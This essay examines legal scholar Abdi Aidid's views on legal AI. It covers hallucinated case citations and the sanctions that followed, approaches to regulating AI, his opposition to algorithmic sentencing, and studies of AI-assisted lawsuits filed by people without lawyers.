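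Suppose a lawyer asks this model for a precedent on injuries from serving carts, and the most likely answer is a nonexistent case, here called *Harlow v. Pan-Atlantic Air*. The model will cite *Harlow* every time the lawyer asks. It now meets Aidid's test for a deterministic technology, but the citation is still false and no easier to recognise as false. The random version might be safer, because a lawyer who asked twice and got two different cases would have reason to be suspicious.

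A case-outcome predictor of the kind Blue J built causes a similar difficulty. It is deterministic, in that the same facts always produce the same output, but it does the uncertain, judgement-heavy work that Aidid associates with probabilistic technology. Once trained, a model like the one in the courier example returns 71 per cent every time someone enters the same facts. If the people coding past decisions had misread one of the factors, it would return the same wrong figure each time, and a single ruling would not expose the mistake because a 71 per cent forecast allows for both results.

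Even the case database he recommends to Mata's lawyers has this weakness. The same keywords return the same list, but a lawyer can't tell from the list whether the search missed a relevant judgment that used different words.

Repeatability and ease of checking are therefore separate properties. A typist can tell that the spacebar has failed because she already knows where the cursor should go. Aidid comes close to saying this when he writes that users of deterministic systems generally know what outcome they are looking for. Repeatability mostly helps engineers, who can reproduce a fault and fix it. A lawyer needs to know how she would discover an error and how long that would take. Checking that a case exists takes a minute, but checking that it supports the argument requires reading it. Making sure the tool hasn't missed a case that defeats the argument may require redoing the research.

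Aidid calls his model "stylized" and leaves the technical boundaries to other fields, so these examples do not invalidate the essay. His advice to catch processual errors before they become ultimate ones does not depend on how a tool works, so it also applies to specialist products. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues on legal research tools that retrieve real documents before writing an answer. The tools still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. Those figures are for older products, but they show why a lawyer should read the case even when a tool links to a genuine database.

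### His 2023 forecasts and the profession in 2026

When Dropbox asked Aidid in 2023 what the next five or ten years would bring, he predicted that lawyers would have an enforceable professional duty to use AI. He thought the benefits to clients were so great that regulators would see lawyers who refused to use it as out of step with people's needs. He also expected that alternative legal service providers would disrupt the economics of law firms, and that a generation of lawyers "utterly unintimidated" by the tools would gain influence. The five-year period ends in 2028, so it is too soon to call the forecasts wrong.

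Courts have since punished careless use of AI. In July 2025 a federal judge in Denver ordered two lawyers for Mike Lindell, the chief executive of MyPillow, to pay $3,000 each for a filing with more than two dozen mistakes (Michigan Public, 2025). The penalties were heavier in Mississippi, where Judge Sharion Aycock cancelled a trial over a lawyer's unpaid fees because both sides had cited invented cases (Legal Cheek, *US judge stops case after lawyers on both sides cite AI-hallucinated cases*, 2026). She also imposed fines and a two-year bar, according to PC Gamer's *Both lawyers in case use hallucinating AI*. A Minnesota lawyer was suspended over fake citations, according to a 2026 news report in the AI Incident Database.

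Researcher Damien Charlotin's database of such cases listed 168 in July 2025, up from 116 in late May (Willison, 2025, *Trial Court Decides Case Based On AI-Hallucinated Caselaw*). A legal commentary on Xira put the worldwide total above 1,000 in 2026. These counts include only the errors that someone caught, and they rise with the use of AI, so they do not measure how often lawyers who use it make such errors. Courts can miss the errors too. Willison's post describes a trial judge who issued an order based on fake cases before an appeal court intervened.

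By 2026 lawyers could hardly plead ignorance, as the lawyers in *Mata* had. A lawyer who filed a motion containing "phantom" quotations told a California judge that he had drafted it with Anthropic's Claude because of "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). Aidid's advice has a practical weakness, because lawyers often turn to AI when they are short of time, which is also when they are most likely to skip checking its output.

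The official responses mostly fit his view that the lawyer's duty matters more than the tool. In *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English court dealt with two cases under its existing power to enforce lawyers' duties to the court. The UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one US state's court rules, under which filings must include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate, whether or not the lawyer used AI.

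A duty to check AI output is compatible with a duty to use AI, and the duty to use it might develop from existing rules. Under the Model Rules, lawyers should already keep up with changes in legal practice. If one lawyer bills thirty hours for research that a competitor does properly in three with AI, the client may reasonably ask whether the first lawyer was competent or the bill was fair. A regulator could act on such a complaint without writing a new rule about AI.

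In 2023 Aidid counted on regulators to push reluctant lawyers towards AI, but he has since given a reason why they may be slow to do so. He told the Canada School of Public Service in 2026 that a profession with both a monopoly and the power to regulate itself is a "perfect petri dish" for anti-competitive behaviour. He expected some professions to use that power to resist AI for a while, and asked whether they would "evolve or die" during that time. In a self-regulating profession, the regulators answer to the same lawyers they would have to push. Education has so far been an easier step. The Law Society of Ontario accredited Law Bytes' *Abdi Aidid on AI, the Law and the Future of Legal Practice* (2025), a podcast interview about AI in legal work, for one hour of lawyers' professionalism training.

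There are early signs of the disruption Aidid forecast, though some of it is coming from inside the profession. In March 2026, Zack Shapiro, a New York lawyer, was interviewed on the same podcast. Geist presents his firm as built around Claude in *Zack Shapiro on the Claude AI Native Law Firm*. Shapiro argues from his own practice that general-purpose AI can already transform legal work. His firm may undercut larger rivals, but it is still a law firm with a licensed lawyer in charge. The alternative providers Aidid had in mind would also need permission to do work that the profession now reserves for its members.

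## Research chair, public service and his views on regulating AI

Aidid was a visiting associate professor at Yale Law School in 2024–2025. His Canada Research Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice is a federally funded Tier 2 post, the level for emerging researchers. Its start date is unclear. The University of Toronto's *41 U of T researchers awarded new or renewed Canada Research Chairs* lists him in the programme's "2024-2" cycle, but the Black Research Network (2025), a group at the university, reported the award on 18 November 2025. The government had announced 259 new and renewed chairs on 22 October (UBC, 2025), probably including his. None of these notices describes his research programme.

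From September 2025 to May 2026, Aidid was the Ian D. Shugart Visiting Scholar at the Canada School of Public Service, which trains federal officials. According to the School's *Ian D. Shugart visiting scholar*, he was to help it explore the ethics of new technology and to work with government departments on privacy. His University of Toronto profile lists no later post. In their 2026 interview, Sarantakis said he believed Aidid was writing a book on AI and ethics. Aidid did not respond to the remark, and his official biographies mention no such book. Sarantakis also described the research chair as being in "AI and ethics", so he may have been speaking loosely.

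### Why he finds "is AI good or bad?" too basic

Much of the interview, which the Canada School of Public Service published on 16 July 2026, concerns regulation. Aidid said he had little interest in debating whether AI is good, because the debate assumes that society could still stop the technology, and he thinks it can't. The debate also assumes that people will keep caring whether a product uses AI. He does not know how his laptop works, and he learned only recently that software sits between his brake pedal and the wheels. He trusts both because they usually work and he knows whom to call when they don't. He expects that if AI had predictable rules and people had somewhere to take complaints, they would lose interest in the technology itself and ask whether a particular use was fair.

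He also has a tactical reason. Some people resist low-stakes tools, such as software that summarises documents, because they dislike sentencing algorithms, and he thinks this makes them less credible. He would rather people discussed what happens to their sense of purpose when a machine has the same skills they built their self-worth on.

His advice to argue about specific uses of AI is sound whether or not AI is unstoppable. A country can reject AI in sentencing, as he wants, and still accept other uses. The comparison with brakes is weaker, because a driver notices at once when brakes fail, while someone wrongly denied a benefit by software may never learn of the mistake and so has no reason to call anyone. Somebody therefore has to keep inspecting software that makes decisions about people, even after the public stops being curious about it.

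### Regulation that makes AI easier to use

Aidid argues that regulation could make the AI market predictable enough for people to use AI with confidence. He thinks people tend to hear a call for regulation as a call for less of something. His counterexample is banking, where regulation has not stopped people from having accounts and lets customers know what to expect.

Lawmakers regulating AI still face the trade-off between rules and standards that Aidid and Alarie hoped computers would let them escape. Aidid would use a rule, such as a speed limit, where lawmakers understand the situation well, and a standard where they don't. Lawmakers can't foresee every gap in highway traffic, for instance, so they tell drivers to merge when it is safe.

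Aidid leans towards regulating AI with standards rather than specific rules. A law against building a particular machine-learning algorithm may matter little in a few years, because developers may have moved on to others. But he warns that a law can also be so open-ended that companies don't know what it requires of them, and he doesn't propose any wording of his own.

His banking example supports using specific rules instead. Bank customers benefit from knowing the terms beforehand, and a standard gives them less certainty until courts have applied it to enough cases. Each case requires someone who was harmed and can afford to sue, which is the access problem his research chair is about. Lawmakers could combine rules and standards. A statute might require lenders to take reasonable care that their software does not discriminate, while a regulator publishes a yearly list of the tests that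 count as reasonable care. Lenders would know what to do that year, and the statute would not go out of date when the technology changed.

Whatever form the law takes, officials need to know what companies are building. Aidid agreed with Sarantakis that an AI product on the market is like a star that may have died before its light reached us, because the important work is already going on inside the laboratories. The strictest model he discusses is prescription drug regulation, which requires a company to tell the regulator what it is doing and get approval before it sells anything. Technologists often object that this would stifle innovation in AI. A lighter option is to require companies to disclose certain information but not make them wait for approval.

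He also mentions requiring approval only for high-risk uses, which he says Europe is considering. The European Union's AI Act already includes duties for high-risk systems, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

Aidid does not choose between these approaches. Disclosure would address his worry about hidden development if the regulator employs people who can understand what companies send it. The high-risk approach fits his preference for judging specific uses, but it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which might both help with homework and screen job applicants. A regulator would probably have to place some duties on the employer who uses the model for hiring, since the developer may not know about that use.

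He expects lawmakers to revise whatever AI laws they write. Governments didn't require seat belts until well after the car appeared, and early developers of elevators expected to install them mainly in private homes. But he doesn't recommend waiting in every case. He thought most wrongdoers still had only off-the-shelf tools that security systems could resist, though he expected a cheap tool for large-scale fraud soon. He wants better protection before then, particularly for older people, whom scammers already target by email and through fake online relationships.

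### Why he would keep AI out of criminal sentencing

Aidid opposes any use of AI in criminal sentencing. He accepts that someone may one day build an algorithm that deters crime as well as possible and has no racial bias, but said, "If we perfect it, I still don't want it." He thinks judges should struggle over sending a person to prison and the whole community should feel the effects.

*The Legal Singularity* leaves room for fully automated adjudication in the distant future. Sentencing is an exception to that vision, and Aidid wants people to look for others. Sarantakis suggested voting as another. Software could work out which candidate best matched a citizen's interests, but the citizen would not have thought about the choice. Aidid agreed that this would undermine the deliberation that representative democracy depends on.

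A defendant could fairly reply that a judge's sleepless night does nothing for him. If three years is the just sentence and a perfect algorithm would impose it, but the judge gives him five, he would spend two extra years in prison under Aidid's principle. Sarantakis touched on this when he said that it is easier to remove bias from an algorithm than from a human. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues made a similar case about bail in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that using an algorithm could greatly reduce the number of people jailed before trial without increasing crime, and could also reduce racial disparities.

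Bail is an easier task for a machine than sentencing, because the judge mainly has to predict what the defendant will do if released. Sentencing also requires a judgment about how much punishment the crime deserves, and nothing that happens later can show whether that judgment was right. People would have to agree on what a perfect sentence is before they could be sure of recognising Aidid's perfect algorithm.

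In an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smuha on Poetic Justice and Generative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues that anyone who says AI improves judging is assuming some ideal of a good judge. Her own ideal, which draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, includes human virtues as well as legal knowledge. A machine without those virtues would fall short of that ideal. Aidid's position is more demanding, since he would reject even a machine that met every test of a good decision.

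His argument is strongest as a claim about the community. If each prison sentence weighs on the person who imposes it, a society has some reason to imprison fewer people. A society that let software decide sentences could fill its prisons without anyone feeling responsible. But this assumes that judges do struggle with their decisions. A judge who has to sentence a dozen people in a morning may not have time to, and then the defendant is still subject to human error while the community benefits little.

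Courts might gain some of this fairness without handing over the decision. Aidid notes that judges distrust sentencing algorithms because the results differ by race, even though the algorithms learned from sentences judges imposed. He hopes that judges who dismissed talk of unconscious bias will listen when the evidence comes from a machine. His objection doesn't seem to rule out a court running such software on its past sentences to find unexplained differences between similar offenders, while still leaving every new sentence to a judge.

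### Wages, jobs, energy and children

Aidid makes the same argument about bias with an example from pay. He imagines that society lets an algorithm set all wages. Workers upload their LinkedIn pages, and a system trained on past wages sets the pay for their next job. It might keep people from earning more than people like them have earned before, and it would continue the gender pay gap, which he illustrates with a man paid 100 cents and a woman paid 79. He thinks people would rush to unplug the system, and he might support that. But women would still earn less wherever humans set the pay, so he proposes paying women more.

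Deleting gender from the data would not be enough, because a career break or a job title can reveal much the same information. If employers followed the system's figures, the unequal wages they paid would later become its training data. Aidid hopes that seeing the bias in a machine will push people to correct it, but a woman who uploads her profile sees only her own figure. Seeing the gap requires comparing the offers made to men and women, which is a practical reason for the disclosure requirements he discusses.

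His concern about junior office jobs extends to gig work, where he says people of colour are also overrepresented. Senior professionals stand to gain the most because AI multiplies the expertise they already have.

Aidid calls AI a massive consumer of energy, but he blames earlier failures to invest in renewable power and wants a broad environmental policy that would cover AI. Those failures may explain why electricity systems were unprepared, but they don't settle who should pay for the demand that AI companies are adding now.

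Aidid worries that some children will depend on chatbots instead of relationships with people. He says that companies choose to make a language model sound like an earnest person whom a child can trust, and that regulators could press them to choose differently. Aidid, who teaches tort law, wants chatbots to be less of an "attractive nuisance", the tort term for a hazard that lures children, such as an unfenced swimming pool. A pool's owner can fence it without filling it in, and a regulator could likewise restrict how much a chatbot imitates a friend while leaving children free to use it for homework.

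### A court terminal for people without lawyers

Aidid's most concrete proposal on access to justice, which he described to Dropbox in 2023, is a court terminal that would turn a typed grievance into a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit. He said that some people's chance to pursue justice depends on putting a complaint into a form a court can read, and that they may lack the education, language skills or money to do it.

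Many people have since found something similar in public chatbots, with no court involved. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) looked for the effects in more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases filed from the 2005 fiscal year onwards, excluding prisoners' cases and organised mass litigation. They compared the periods before and after capable language models became available. They also matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, which record filings and orders, and ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026.

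The share of cases in which someone had no lawyer stayed around 11 per cent until 2022 and reached 16.8 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. Almost all the increase came from people bringing lawsuits without a lawyer, who filed an average of 19,705 cases a year from 2015 to 2022 and 39,167 in 2025. The growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the early work is writing down what happened. There was almost none in patent and securities cases. The AI detector flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 18 per cent of those from early 2026. These included complaints by lawyers, so the figure does not show how many people without lawyers used AI.

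For cases that ended within 180 days of filing, Shah and Levy found that the mix of results for people without lawyers had changed little:

| Result | Before AI | Since AI |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| Settlement | about 20% | 23% |
| Person without a lawyer lost | 19% | 13% |
| Person without a lawyer won | under 1% | under 1% |

The counts behind these shares also rose, settlements from roughly 390 to more than 900 a quarter and dismissals from roughly 1,200 to more than 2,500. If AI brought the additional people to court, it may have helped several hundred more people settle each quarter, while more than a thousand others had their cases dismissed. The counts do not measure what the settlements were worth, and they omit cases that lasted longer than six months.

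The study also cannot show whether AI improved anyone's chances. Shah and Levy did not link the complaints they tested for AI text to the results of those cases, so their averages combine people who used AI with people who didn't. Chatbots also became available to everyone at about the same time, so there was no comparison group, and Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) names rising household debt and federal agencies' retreat from enforcing consumer and civil rights law as other possible causes. It adds that, in Shah and Levy's data, filings by people without lawyers rose 42 per cent between 2008 and 2012, long before ChatGPT. Debt is a poor explanation, because people who fall behind on their debts usually get sued, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell. The loss of federal enforcement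 may have contributed in 2025, but the share of cases without lawyers had already climbed to 14.5 per cent in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024. AI therefore seems likely to explain a large part of the rise, though nobody can say how large.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, came closer to testing whether AI helps. He analysed 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers, mostly comparing recent ones written in a style that resembled AI writing with recent ones that were not. The AI-like complaints cited more law, but 61.1 per cent of them were dismissed, against 53.6 per cent of the others, and they were no more likely to win. This doesn't prove that AI harmed the cases, because AI may encourage people with weak claims to sue, and a test of style will mostly identify those who pasted in a chatbot's text without editing it.

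Both studies support Aidid's belief that the difficulty of drafting keeps people out of court, since many more people went to court once drafting became easy. They give less support to the hope that a well-formed complaint leads to a remedy. A federal complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and a chatbot can add citations without having the facts. Neither study tested a terminal designed by a court, which could ask a tenant for her lease and the dates when the heating failed, or warn her that she had missed a deadline.

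Shah and Levy also covered only federal courts, while tenants' disputes in the United States mostly go to state courts. They expect a larger increase there but have not measured it. A tenant facing eviction is usually the defendant, so the terminal would need to help her draft a defence as well, because help with complaints alone would make it easier for landlords to evict her.

The increase also takes up judges' time. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* describes how a man named Sauve used ChatGPT and Claude to refile a dismissed case with 50 additional filings. Staff had to read and catalogue each one before Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again in a 14-page ruling. Schiltz called the trend "an existential threat to the federal courts". Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, cases involving people without lawyers were generating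 158 per cent more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. The cases were not taking longer to finish, so the courts had coped until then.

Only Congress can add federal judges, and according to Shah and Levy, current guidance forbids existing judges from using AI to draft opinions. They suggest relaxing that ban or creating a lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI. Aidid has reason to take such ideas seriously. The judges who read these filings also sentence criminals, and if his terminal brought in many more lawsuits and the courts got no extra help, they would have less time for the decisions he wants to keep them up at night.
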